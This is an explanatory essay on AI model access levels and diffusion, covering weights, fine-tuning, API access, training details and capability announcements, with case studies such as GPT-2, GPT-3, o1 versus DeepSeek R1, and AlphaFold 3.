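# Sharing an AI system by degrees: how weights, fine-tuning, prompting and information affect who can use it

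## What a lab can share, and how a system spreads

An AI lab, meaning a company or research group that trains AI models, must decide how much access to give others to each model. It can keep the model private, let customers send it questions over the internet, or put the whole model online for anyone to download, with several steps in between. Wider access brings revenue, outside research and applications that the lab would not have thought of, but it also makes the model available to fraudsters, malware writers and competitors. So a lab often wants some people to benefit from a system and others to go without, and how far it can achieve this depends a good deal on what it shares. The selected parties are the people or organisations that a lab or government chooses for some level of access. Spread is any way that people outside that group come to use the system or an equivalent of it.

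### Weights, and what people do with them

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of large numbers of connected simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. For a leading model, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and development costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

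Running a model, which engineers call inference, means passing an input (a prompt) through the weights to get an output. This costs far less than training but is still expensive for a large model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion weights. The original stores each weight in two bytes, so the file takes up 810 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to one byte halves that. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 at the time. They estimated that the rounded version would need at least eight chips, or $200,000, and the original at least twelve, or $300,000, with room for its longest inputs. These figures exclude servers and electricity. A small model, such as one with 8 billion weights, can run on a personal computer.

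Most users never face these costs, because the provider runs the model for them. They use it through a website or an app, or their software connects to it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for instance, may send each customer's question through an API to a lab's computers and display the answer. The shop pays by the amount of text, and the weights stay with the lab.

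Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, to suit it to a task such as legal drafting or to a language the original data barely covered. It takes much less data and computing than the original training. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on their own machines. Some labs also offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads the data and the lab trains the model on its own computers. The customer can then use the altered model without having its weights.

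Safeguards are the measures a lab takes against harmful use. A lab can train the model to refuse certain requests, use programs called filters or classifiers to screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, monitor how customers use the service, and check who opens an account. Of these safeguards, a file of weights includes only the refusal training. The rest belong to the system built around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has built around several models.

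### Information and tool

A trained model is both information and a tool, and Shevlane (2022) builds a theory of sharing on this distinction in *Structured Access*. The model is a file that people can inspect, copy and send to each other, and on the right computer it can be used to write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can share the file, or let people use the model without giving them the file. Shevlane compares the second option to a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building but teaches them very little about how to construct another one.

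Structured access is Shevlane's name for lending the tool under controls. The alternative is to publish some information about a system and withhold the rest. This works for facts, since a hospital can disclose one item from a patient's record and keep the next one private. It works badly for know-how, which has many applications, because there is no point at which the recipient knows enough for the good ones but not the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the code that produces text, so only users persistent enough to find a substitute online had a working chatbot. Shevlane allows that persistent users may on average be more responsible, but relying on that is an imprecise way to control what a chatbot says to people.

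Mistakes in sharing information are also hard to correct, because the lab cannot take the information back (it cannot recall published weights, for example) and recipients can easily pass it on. Shevlane's shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent they are already irreversible. A lab that has only given people access to the tool can still restrict or withdraw that access when harms appear.

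For the loan to work, the lab needs two kinds of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Shevlane's main example is OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, a language model it offered through an API from 2020. The company treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and judged the rest case by case (such as writing social media posts). It could monitor customers' use and cut off those who broke the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another like it. A ban on spam achieves little if spammers can retrain the model themselves. So the lab keeps the weights and training code to itself, secures its servers, and may cap each customer's queries so that nobody collects enough answers to train a substitute.

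Structured access is easiest when the model runs on the developer's computers. Shevlane also considers using licence keys, encrypted weights or tamper-resistant hardware to control software on the user's own machine, but expects this to be difficult. A developer may still have to run the model on the user's machine, as in a self-driving car, which won't always have a good internet connection.

Later writers have used "structured access" more broadly. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in progressively larger versions over nine months, and people could download each one. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts this kind of gradual release as structured access and gives GPT-2 as an example. Shevlane had expressly excluded it. Smaller versions were worse at everything, so limiting size was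 a crude way to hold back the risky abilities in particular, and users were free to modify what they had downloaded. The narrower sense is more useful because it shows whether the lab still controls the model after sharing it.

Structured access lets whoever runs the computers decide who may do what, and the company running them has something to sell. Shevlane addresses this drawback, answering that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model distributes less power than people suppose. Each user can use a published model as they like but gains no say over how others use it. Weak parties also don't always benefit most from a tool that everyone can get. When handcuffs became widely available, the police kept the power to make arrests. These replies weaken the idea that publication is democratic by nature. They are less reassuring about the labs, because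 outside rule-setting was still a proposal when Shevlane wrote, and OpenAI was deciding for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit.

### Scales of access

Lending and handing over are two broad options, and labs have found many positions within each. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the releases of 2018 to 2022 along six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer has access, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher;
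- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
- hosted access, where users type into an interface on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney;
- cloud-based or API access, as with GPT-3;
- downloadable, where users get the model but some components, such as the training data, stay private;
- fully open, where everything is public, as with GPT-J from the research collective EleutherAI.

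Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a schedule for moving between them, and the developer can lose control of that schedule. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Solaiman treats two other things separately from the scale. The first is gating, in which a developer can restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to people it has approved. The second is the release of material besides the model, such as a technical paper, the training code, the settings and the measurements logged during training. All of this helps others replicate the work, whether or not they have access to the model.

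Brammer's study reworked the scale into seven levels and made publishing a paper one of them, because a paper can prove that an ability is possible and can make it easier to replicate. Bengio and colleagues also list seven sharing options, adapted from a 2024 scheme. The schemes all begin with a fully closed level but divide the remaining levels differently.

| What the recipient gets | Solaiman | Brammer | Bengio and colleagues |
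|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a system can do something | No separate level | Paper publication | No separate level |
| Details of how the developer trained it | Listed apart, as components for replication | Paper publication | Data and code accompany the weights in the two most open options |
| Ability to prompt it | Hosted; cloud-based or API | Query API; modular API, which shows more of the model's workings | Hosted; API access to the model |
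| Ability to fine-tune it while the provider keeps the weights | A possible addition to API access | No separate level | API access to fine-tuning |
| Weights, for selected parties | Downloadable, with a gate | Gated downloadable | No separate level |
| Weights, for anyone | Downloadable, without a gate; fully open | Non-gated downloadable; fully open | Open-weight; weights, data and code with use restrictions; fully open |

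The gaps in these lists matter to a lab that wants to choose its recipients. Brammer's paper level covers both the news that a system can do something and the method for building it, though a lab can easily announce the capability and keep the method secret. Only the 2026 list gives fine-tuning a separate entry, and it has no row for a lab that gives its weights to one partner or one government.

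A lab can share an AI system at five levels. Capability knowledge is knowing that a system can do something, without knowing how its developer made it. Training details are the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the algorithms, the settings and the computing budget. Prompting access is the ability to send inputs to a model on the provider's computers and receive its outputs. Fine-tuning access is the ability to train the model further on one's own data while the provider keeps the weights. The last level is the weights themselves, which a lab may give to selected parties or publish for anyone to download. Weights published this way are called open weights.

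Any such ladder is a simplification. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, object that the word "spectrum" suggests each step up adds usefulness in steady proportion, and in the same way for every model and purpose. They prefer to split an access decision into three parts. The model aspect is the thing shared, such as code, weights, training data or outputs. The access style is what the recipient may do with it, such as sample outputs from it, inspect it, fine-tune it or modify it. The access group is who gets the permission, from the company's own staff through governments and outside auditors to the general public. Suppose a lab lets an auditor examine a model's internal computations on the lab's premises but change nothing. The auditor sees more than a fine-tuning customer does but can do less, so the arrangement has no natural place on a ladder, though it is easy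 to describe as an aspect, a style and a group.

Kembery and colleagues add that a user with access to one component may be able to extract information about another. Solaiman gives the example of outsiders who worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models, which were not part of the release, by running a testing tool from EleutherAI through OpenAI's API. A lab that thinks it has granted only prompting access may also have revealed some training details.

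Solaiman and colleagues, writing two years after the six-level scale, distinguish what a developer makes available from what people can in fact use. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, but few can afford the $200,000 of chips needed to run it. Renting chips by the hour makes it easier. A well-designed chat window lets millions of people use a closed model even though they could never install one, including would-be criminals with no technical skill.

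### Telling some people and not others

Structured access controls what people do with a system. A lab can also choose whom to share with and what to tell them. Selective information sharing, a term from 2022 writing on AI strategy, means telling cautious actors things that one keeps from incautious ones. An actor is cautious if it makes serious efforts to prevent its AI systems from pursuing harmful aims of their own. The setting is a race in which a lab close to building a very powerful system worries that its own system may be unsafe, and also that a more careless rival will get there first if it waits. If a rival's accident could hurt everyone, the lab has good reason to help that rival with safety and equally good reason not to help it go faster.

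A lab that followed this policy would publish safety techniques that had worked, in the hope that even careless developers would adopt them. It would demonstrate its strongest system's abilities only to some parties. It would guard the weights as closely as it could, because anyone who stole them would have the finished system without having to build it.

The difficulty is that much information belongs in more than one of those categories. If a lab had a system that could find and exploit security holes unaided, a demonstration would be strong evidence of danger and might persuade other labs and governments to slow down. Every rival would also learn from it that the ability is within reach and worth pursuing. Evidence about how large a risk is is largely the same as evidence about how capable systems have become. Methods overlap too. Rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly is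 a way to make it behave as its developers intend, and it is also part of how labs turn a raw model into a product that people will pay for.

For mixed material like this, the proposal is to decide case by case, and sometimes to share with cautious labs without publishing. This avoids the problem that undermined the DialoGPT release, because the lab filters who receives the know-how instead of trying to filter how it is used. Shevlane's other two points still apply. A careful lab can have a careless employee or an intruder in its network, and the lab that shared the information cannot make anyone forget it. The proposal also leaves open how to tell which actors are cautious enough, and a lab in a race may easily favour its friends when it judges this.

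### Three routes of spread

A system can spread beyond the selected parties when someone copies it, reproduces it, or lets others use it through their own access. Outsiders end up with something different in each case.

A system spreads by copying when its weights file is leaked, stolen or passed on by a recipient. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a predecessor of Llama 3.1, to researchers whose applications it approved one by one. According to Brammer, the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests. Outsiders who obtain a leaked copy have the same model as the approved recipients. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues had found no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft of model weights.

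Developers can reproduce a system without its weights by building a different model of similar ability, with whatever safeguards they choose to give it. OpenAI kept the weights of its model o1 private, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own model, R1, which performed comparably on a number of standard tests. Developers reproducing a system can draw on published research and their own experiments, or they can train a new model to imitate the original's answers (distillation).

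In passed-on use, an outsider uses a model through someone else's access, without getting a copy of it. A researcher with an approved account might lend a colleague the password, or share a screen and type in the colleague's questions. Solaiman names both as ways around access restrictions. Passed-on use also includes customers reselling their access and thieves stealing login details.

One route can also lead to another. An outsider with a borrowed password might collect thousands of the system's answers and train a model on them, moving from passed-on use to reproduction.

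### Four questions

The same four questions apply at every level of access, from hearing a rumour of what a system can do to having its weights.

Cost, skill and formal permission all limit what a recipient can do with what a lab shares. The recipient may also be able to work out things the lab did not mean to reveal.

A system may spread further if a recipient shares it deliberately, handles it carelessly or has it stolen. Choosing trustworthy recipients reduces some of these risks more than others.

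Monitoring a shared system involves tracking both how it is used and who it spreads to, because a lab might have a full record of what its approved users do without knowing who else is using the system through them.

Whether the lab can take the system back depends partly on whether cutting off a selected party also cuts off the outsiders who got the system through that party.

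## Knowledge of what a system can do

The least a lab can share about a system is capability knowledge, which covers only what the system can do. Even this can lead others to reproduce the system, because a developer with enough money and skill may be able to work out the rest.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and seeing that someone else has built one can also be valuable information. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An adversary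 has countless ways to do harm and must search for an effective one, so anyone who singles out the most potent options shortens the search.

Training details, such as a list of settings or a dataset, are mostly data hazards. Capability knowledge is an idea hazard, and a vivid demonstration of an ability that specialists already knew about is an attention hazard. Capability knowledge and training details can overlap, since a lab that names the broad technique behind a new ability has shared an idea about the method as well as the result. Bostrom catalogues these hazards but leaves open how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of information.

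### From an announcement to a rival system

Suppose a lab announces that its model can complete a month-long engineering project without help, but doesn't explain how. A rival has been considering a research programme with the same goal, which would cost $50 million and earn $200 million if it succeeded. The rival's managers had given it a 20% chance of success, so its expected earnings were $40 million, less than its cost. Much of their doubt was about whether anyone could do it with current methods. The announcement removes that part of their doubt, and if they now put the chance at 50%, the expected earnings rise to $100 million.

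After the announcement, managers move engineers and chips from other projects, and investors who had turned the idea down may reconsider. The team also has fewer approaches to search through because it knows roughly what kind of system can do the task, and it can measure its own attempts against any test scores in the announcement. When an attempt fails, the team has good reason to try another approach because it knows that at least one works.

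All this depends on the rival believing the announcement and being able to act on it. A claim without evidence removes little doubt, and a group without chips can't do much with the information. Staying silent doesn't always help, either. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable.

### When rivals know where they stand

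An announcement also lets rivals judge how far ahead or behind they are, which could make them more careful or less. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model to work out when each happens. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Chance gives each state a research capability $x$, anywhere from zero to some maximum. Each state then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance one for one, so a state's performance in the race is $k = x - s$. The better performer is more likely to win:

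$$P(\text{state 1 wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

The decisiveness of the race, $m$, is how much a lead counts compared with luck. At $m = 0$, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if $m$ is 1, and 88% of the time if $m$ is 20.

The winner uses the technology, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe victory by its rival at $1 - \eta$. Emery-Xu and colleagues call $\eta$ enmity, and it measures how much a state minds losing. Cutting safety raises a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance that its victory ends in disaster.

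Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information conditions:

| Condition | What each state knows | How the states behave |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Neither its own capability nor its rival's | Both choose the same level of safety |
| Private | Only its own capability | Strong states take more care, and weak ones cut corners |
| Public | Both capabilities | Distant rivals take more care, and close ones cut corners |

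The unknown condition is never riskier than the private one, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. The unknown condition is also the least realistic, since most developers have some idea of their own abilities.

In a highly decisive race, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, provided capabilities vary widely enough. If luck plays no part, a leader in the public condition gives up as much performance for safety as it can without being overtaken. With enmity at 0.9, a leader whose capability is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. A leader only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance. In the private condition the danger comes from weak states, but without luck a weak state wins only against another weak one. Two weak states meet less often than two closely matched ones.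 The chance that both states are in the bottom tenth of the range is 1 in 100, while the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is about 1 in 5.

This changes when luck plays a larger part in who wins. Close rivals who know they are close gain less by cutting corners, and they quickly become more careful. Weak states that don't know their rival's capability adjust more slowly, and they now win more often. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge whenever $m$ is below about 6. In an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, public knowledge was more dangerous between bitter rivals, but the better performer always won in that model.

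Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check this, believed it was far behind, and built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. But information sped up the race to launch satellites. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 was public proof that the contest was close, and the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases show how the mechanisms could work, but they don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it.

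An AI lab can draw only limited lessons from the model. Nobody has measured $m$ for AI, so it is hard to say which side of the threshold the labs are on. The model also assumes a fixed set of competitors with fixed capabilities, so an announcement cannot prompt anyone to enter the race or show them that a goal is within reach. It therefore covers only what rivals learn about each other and leaves out the idea hazard.

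In the model, decisiveness is also fixed and known to both sides, but a real announcement can change it. When a lab shows that more computing power reliably produces a better system, rivals learn where extra effort will pay off, and luck matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar shift in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on the bomb and becoming less cautious. Rivals' knowledge that they are close is most dangerous when the race is more decisive, and an AI lab's announcement could both give them that knowledge and make the race more decisive.

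In a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### How GPT-3's success spread

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 project for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied how other developers came to have models like GPT-3. He made case studies of nine language models, including GPT-3, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. For each model he recorded or estimated the date, the cost, the size of the team and what the developer had published.

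A lab that announces a new ability may not know who is acting on the news. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and its accuracy was about 2% worse on average across 14 tests. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021. For that year, OpenAI could not have learned from DeepMind's publications that a rival had a better model.

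Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that made it easier or more likely for others to build similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models. Publicity mattered most for the strongest rivals. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not been convinced of how useful these models were or how predictably they improved with size. Publicity was not enough for smaller groups. EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of the study, partly because it lacked chips. Across the cases, Cottier judges computing power to be the main obstacle, followed by expertise.

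*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) gives a best guess that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling up language models by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. The estimate is based partly on how early GPT-3 arrived compared with trends in the computing power used for training, and partly on researchers' recollections. One researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year sooner. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but that colleagues at DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models.

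Six months is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is thin. Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google were responding to inside information, the paper or the excitement that came later. OpenAI also published many of GPT-3's training details along with its results, so the case does not separate the effect of knowing what GPT-3 could do from the effect of knowing how it was trained.

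The later excitement is a good example of an attention hazard. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper, and Cottier puts the delay at about four months. OpenAI also wrote the paper to avoid hype and included a discussion of the model's weaknesses. Interest surged only after people with access to the API began posting demonstrations on Twitter. Once a lab offers prompting access, its customers can publicize what the model can do, even if the lab's own paper is restrained. At least two developers at leading labs told Cottier informally that news sometimes leaks between those labs even before publication.

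### From o1 to R1

OpenAI was more guarded about o1. On 12 September 2024 it released an early version, o1-preview, with the announcement *Learning to reason with LLMs*. Before answering, o1 writes a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which it works through the problem and corrects its mistakes. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a first attempt, compared with 12% for the earlier model GPT-4o.

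OpenAI withheld o1's data, algorithm and settings, but disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. It also said that performance kept improving with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question. It published a few sample reasoning traces but otherwise showed users only summaries, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. The software developer Simon Willison interprets that reason as a wish to stop other developers from training their models on o1's reasoning (Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). Rivals therefore knew what o1 could do, had a broad hint about the method and could try the model themselves.

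DeepSeek released its comparable model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after o1 was announced. The gap between GPT-3 and Gopher was seven months. The shorter gap doesn't show that the announcement led DeepSeek to start work on R1. If DeepSeek had already started, o1 might have encouraged the work or sped it up, but can't have been the reason it began.

According to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek also had its own large language model, V3-Base, to start from, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm published in 2024. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites another relevant method, public since 2022, in which a model improves by writing out explanations for its decisions and learning from them. A lab that already had a strong model and knew this research may not have needed much help from OpenAI.

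Developers can also catch up quickly by training on o1's outputs. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples obtained through o1's API was enough for an existing model to beat o1-preview on the AIME. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek used its models' outputs. If so, prompting access partly explains how DeepSeek caught up so quickly.

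Other teams started from the same announcement and made less progress. Qin and colleagues began work when o1 came out and reported on their first four weeks. With only 327 examples, training a model on complete explorations of a problem, including wrong turns, raised its score on a mathematics test by about 8 percentage points more than training on tidy solutions did. They were not trying to match o1, which they thought would be extremely hard with the information and resources they had. Their experiments included models that scored each step of the reasoning, and trees of possible next steps. In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues published *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap to o1 that started from OpenAI's remark about reinforcement learning. Searching through possible solutions was one of its four main components.

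DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with a simpler method. It rewarded the model for correct final answers in the right format, and did not use a second model to judge the reasoning. OpenAI's hint was consistent with several plausible methods, and developers still had to find one that worked at full scale. As with GPT-3, the news probably helped most a developer that already had the means to act on it. How much time it saved DeepSeek is unknown.

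### Warning people without helping rivals

Secrecy has a serious drawback, because the people an ability could harm also need to know about it. A government can't regulate something it has never heard of, and a company can't defend its software against a kind of attack it believes is impossible. Labs that announce what their unreleased models can do warn these people, but they also inform their competitors.

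Suppose a lab finds that its unreleased model can break an encryption method that experts had reviewed for years. The lab could tell only the method's designers, but cryptographers responsible for similar methods would have good reason to want the same facts, including how long the attack took and what it cost. Rival labs could also learn from those facts that code-breaking is a promising skill to train for, and roughly how much time and money a result takes.

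Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on what people can do with the time it gives them. Suppose rivals would match an ability in 18 months if they heard nothing, and in 12 if the lab announced it. The six-month difference is Cottier's central estimate for GPT-3. Announcing the ability would then give defenders 12 months to prepare instead of none. For software flaws, which people can repair, 12 months of work is probably worth more than six months of delay, but the delay could be worth more for an ability with no known defence.

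A lab can try to get both by briefing only governments and the most exposed companies. But the news may leak, and private briefings leave out the public and anyone the lab didn't think to invite, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. People outside the briefings must also take the lab's word for what its models can do. An exaggerated claim, like Khrushchev's about his missiles, can start a race without telling anyone what to prepare for. A lab could reduce this problem by letting an outside evaluator test the unreleased model and publish whether the ability is real, but not how the lab achieved it.

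## Training details

Training details let a developer who wants to reproduce a system skip much of the original developer's trial and error. The second developer still has to train a model, but already knows what to train, what data to use, and roughly how many chips are needed.

### What each detail saves

The architecture sets how many layers of units a network has, how they connect, and which of them run on a given input. It is easy to share because a short program can describe it completely. With it, someone reproducing the system doesn't need to use computing power to compare designs.

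Data is harder to pass on. A lab may disclose where its text came from, how it mixed the sources, and how it filtered out junk and duplicates. These details spare anyone reproducing the model many small training runs to compare mixtures. They must still collect and clean the text themselves, and may be unable to get material that the lab licensed or produced itself.

Algorithms are the procedures for adjusting the weights, such as the reinforcement learning method used to train R1. Settings are the numbers a developer must choose before training, such as how far to move the weights at each step. If the steps are too large, a run can fail after weeks of work, and if they are too small, the run wastes chip time. A developer without the original settings has to pay for trial runs to find good settings.

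Developers face a similar choice when they divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. In 2022 DeepMind reported that developers had been making their models too large. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed its 280-billion-weight Gopher model after training on more than four times as much text with about the same amount of computing. DeepMind kept Chinchilla's weights private, but any developer could use the finding. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues suggest in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that DeepMind's paper may have increased the number of actors able to build powerful language models.

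Accounts of failed experiments can save a rival months of work on methods that fail. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reports that it tried step-by-step scoring and tree search without success. Other teams had been exploring both as ways to reproduce o1.

The computing budget teaches no technique, but it tells a rival's managers roughly what to spend and whether they can afford to try.

### What an efficiency gain is worth

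Developers measure training compute in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Suppose a lab trained a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and then publishes a method that gets the same result with a third as many. An H100 chip can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Assume that it manages 40% of that in practice and costs $2 an hour to rent. If $C$ is the number of operations the old method needs and $g$ is the efficiency gain, the cost of a training run in dollars is

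$$\text{cost} = 2 \times \frac{C}{g \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600}$$

A rival using the old method ($g = 1$) needs 208 million chip-hours, which cost $417 million. The new method ($g = 3$) reduces this to 69 million chip-hours and $139 million. On 25,000 chips, the run takes under four months instead of almost a year.

These inputs are plausible for a leading model. In a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov considers the same starting figure for Anthropic's Fable 5 and a threefold gain from methods that became available later in 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a rival using year-old methods needs about six times as much computing for the same model.

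A small developer may gain less than the sum implies, because many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ operations and by a factor of 4 at $10^{25}$.

The $139 million also covers only one successful run. Developers run many experiments first, and they may use a lot of computing to generate artificial training data or to train the models that supply rewards. Regulators' methods of counting compute often miss this work, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*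 (You). Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but $139 million is still a small part of what a leading lab spends.

Organizations other than the leading labs also have AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total is probably under half even with the labs inside Google and Meta included. But anyone reproducing a model needs tens of thousands of these chips working together, as well as the data and engineers who can tell why a run is going wrong.

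### How students reproduced GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use the model to generate disinformation and spam. It published a paper and the code that defines the model, but not the training code or the dataset. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share risky work, describes a trained model as roughly the sum of code, data and compute. Developers could collect similar text from the public internet, and training required about $25,000 to $50,000 of computing.

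In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 model and planned to publish it. Leahy had barely used the relevant software before and spent about 200 hours on the project. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's code was "basically 80% of what you need". His model was much worse than GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who had led a similar project, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but used too little data and probably missed some important settings.

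Leahy never published the model. The head of OpenAI's policy team explained on a call how people might misuse it, but Leahy was not fully convinced. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that although the model was fairly harmless, researchers should get used to releasing things cautiously before more dangerous systems arrived, and Leahy agreed at once.

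Two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, in August. On most tests of how well it predicted text, it was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest. The students had emailed some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice and got no reply. In September a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model that also gave users more control over the text. OpenAI released its full model in November, and an employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

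Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious users by about four to seven months. OpenAI needed everyone who could reproduce the model to show restraint, and Leahy thought that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could reproduce it if they had the computing power. All the projects Shevlane describes trained on Google's cloud service, and Google gave Leahy free access. Google seemed keen to have developers write GPT-2 code for its chips, because anyone building on that code would probably keep using those chips. So a lab can't rely on the cost of computing to prevent reproduction if another company has a reason to cover that cost.

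### AlphaFold 3 and its imitators

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins form with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper described the algorithms step by step but did not include the code or weights. Outsiders could use the model through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept most drug-like molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because reviewers and readers could not test the claims properly. On 11 November, Google DeepMind published the code and began offering the weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial use only.

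By then other groups had built their own models by following the paper. Baidu released a version in August, and the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. On a standard test of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, Chai-1 was right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 six days after Google DeepMind opened applications. They reported similar accuracy, estimated that AlphaFold 3 had needed about four times as much computing time, and let anyone use their model commercially. A drug company could therefore download a close equivalent without applying to Google DeepMind.

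The field was unusually favourable to imitators. The main training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which scientists have contributed since 1971, and the model needed far less computing power than a leading language model. Because the data was public and the method had been published, Google DeepMind's control of the weights kept others from having a comparable model for only a few months.

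### Cheap versions of R1's training

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with the paper in January 2025, so nobody needed to reproduce the model to use it. But DeepSeek did not release the training data or code, and many researchers wanted to try the method on their own models. Their results give some idea of how useful the method was without R1's weights.

Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, made the cheapest attempt, which took only days. They applied the method to a model with 3 billion weights and a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its answers, for less than $30 of computing. This reproduced the effect of the training in one narrow game, but the model's general ability was far below R1's.

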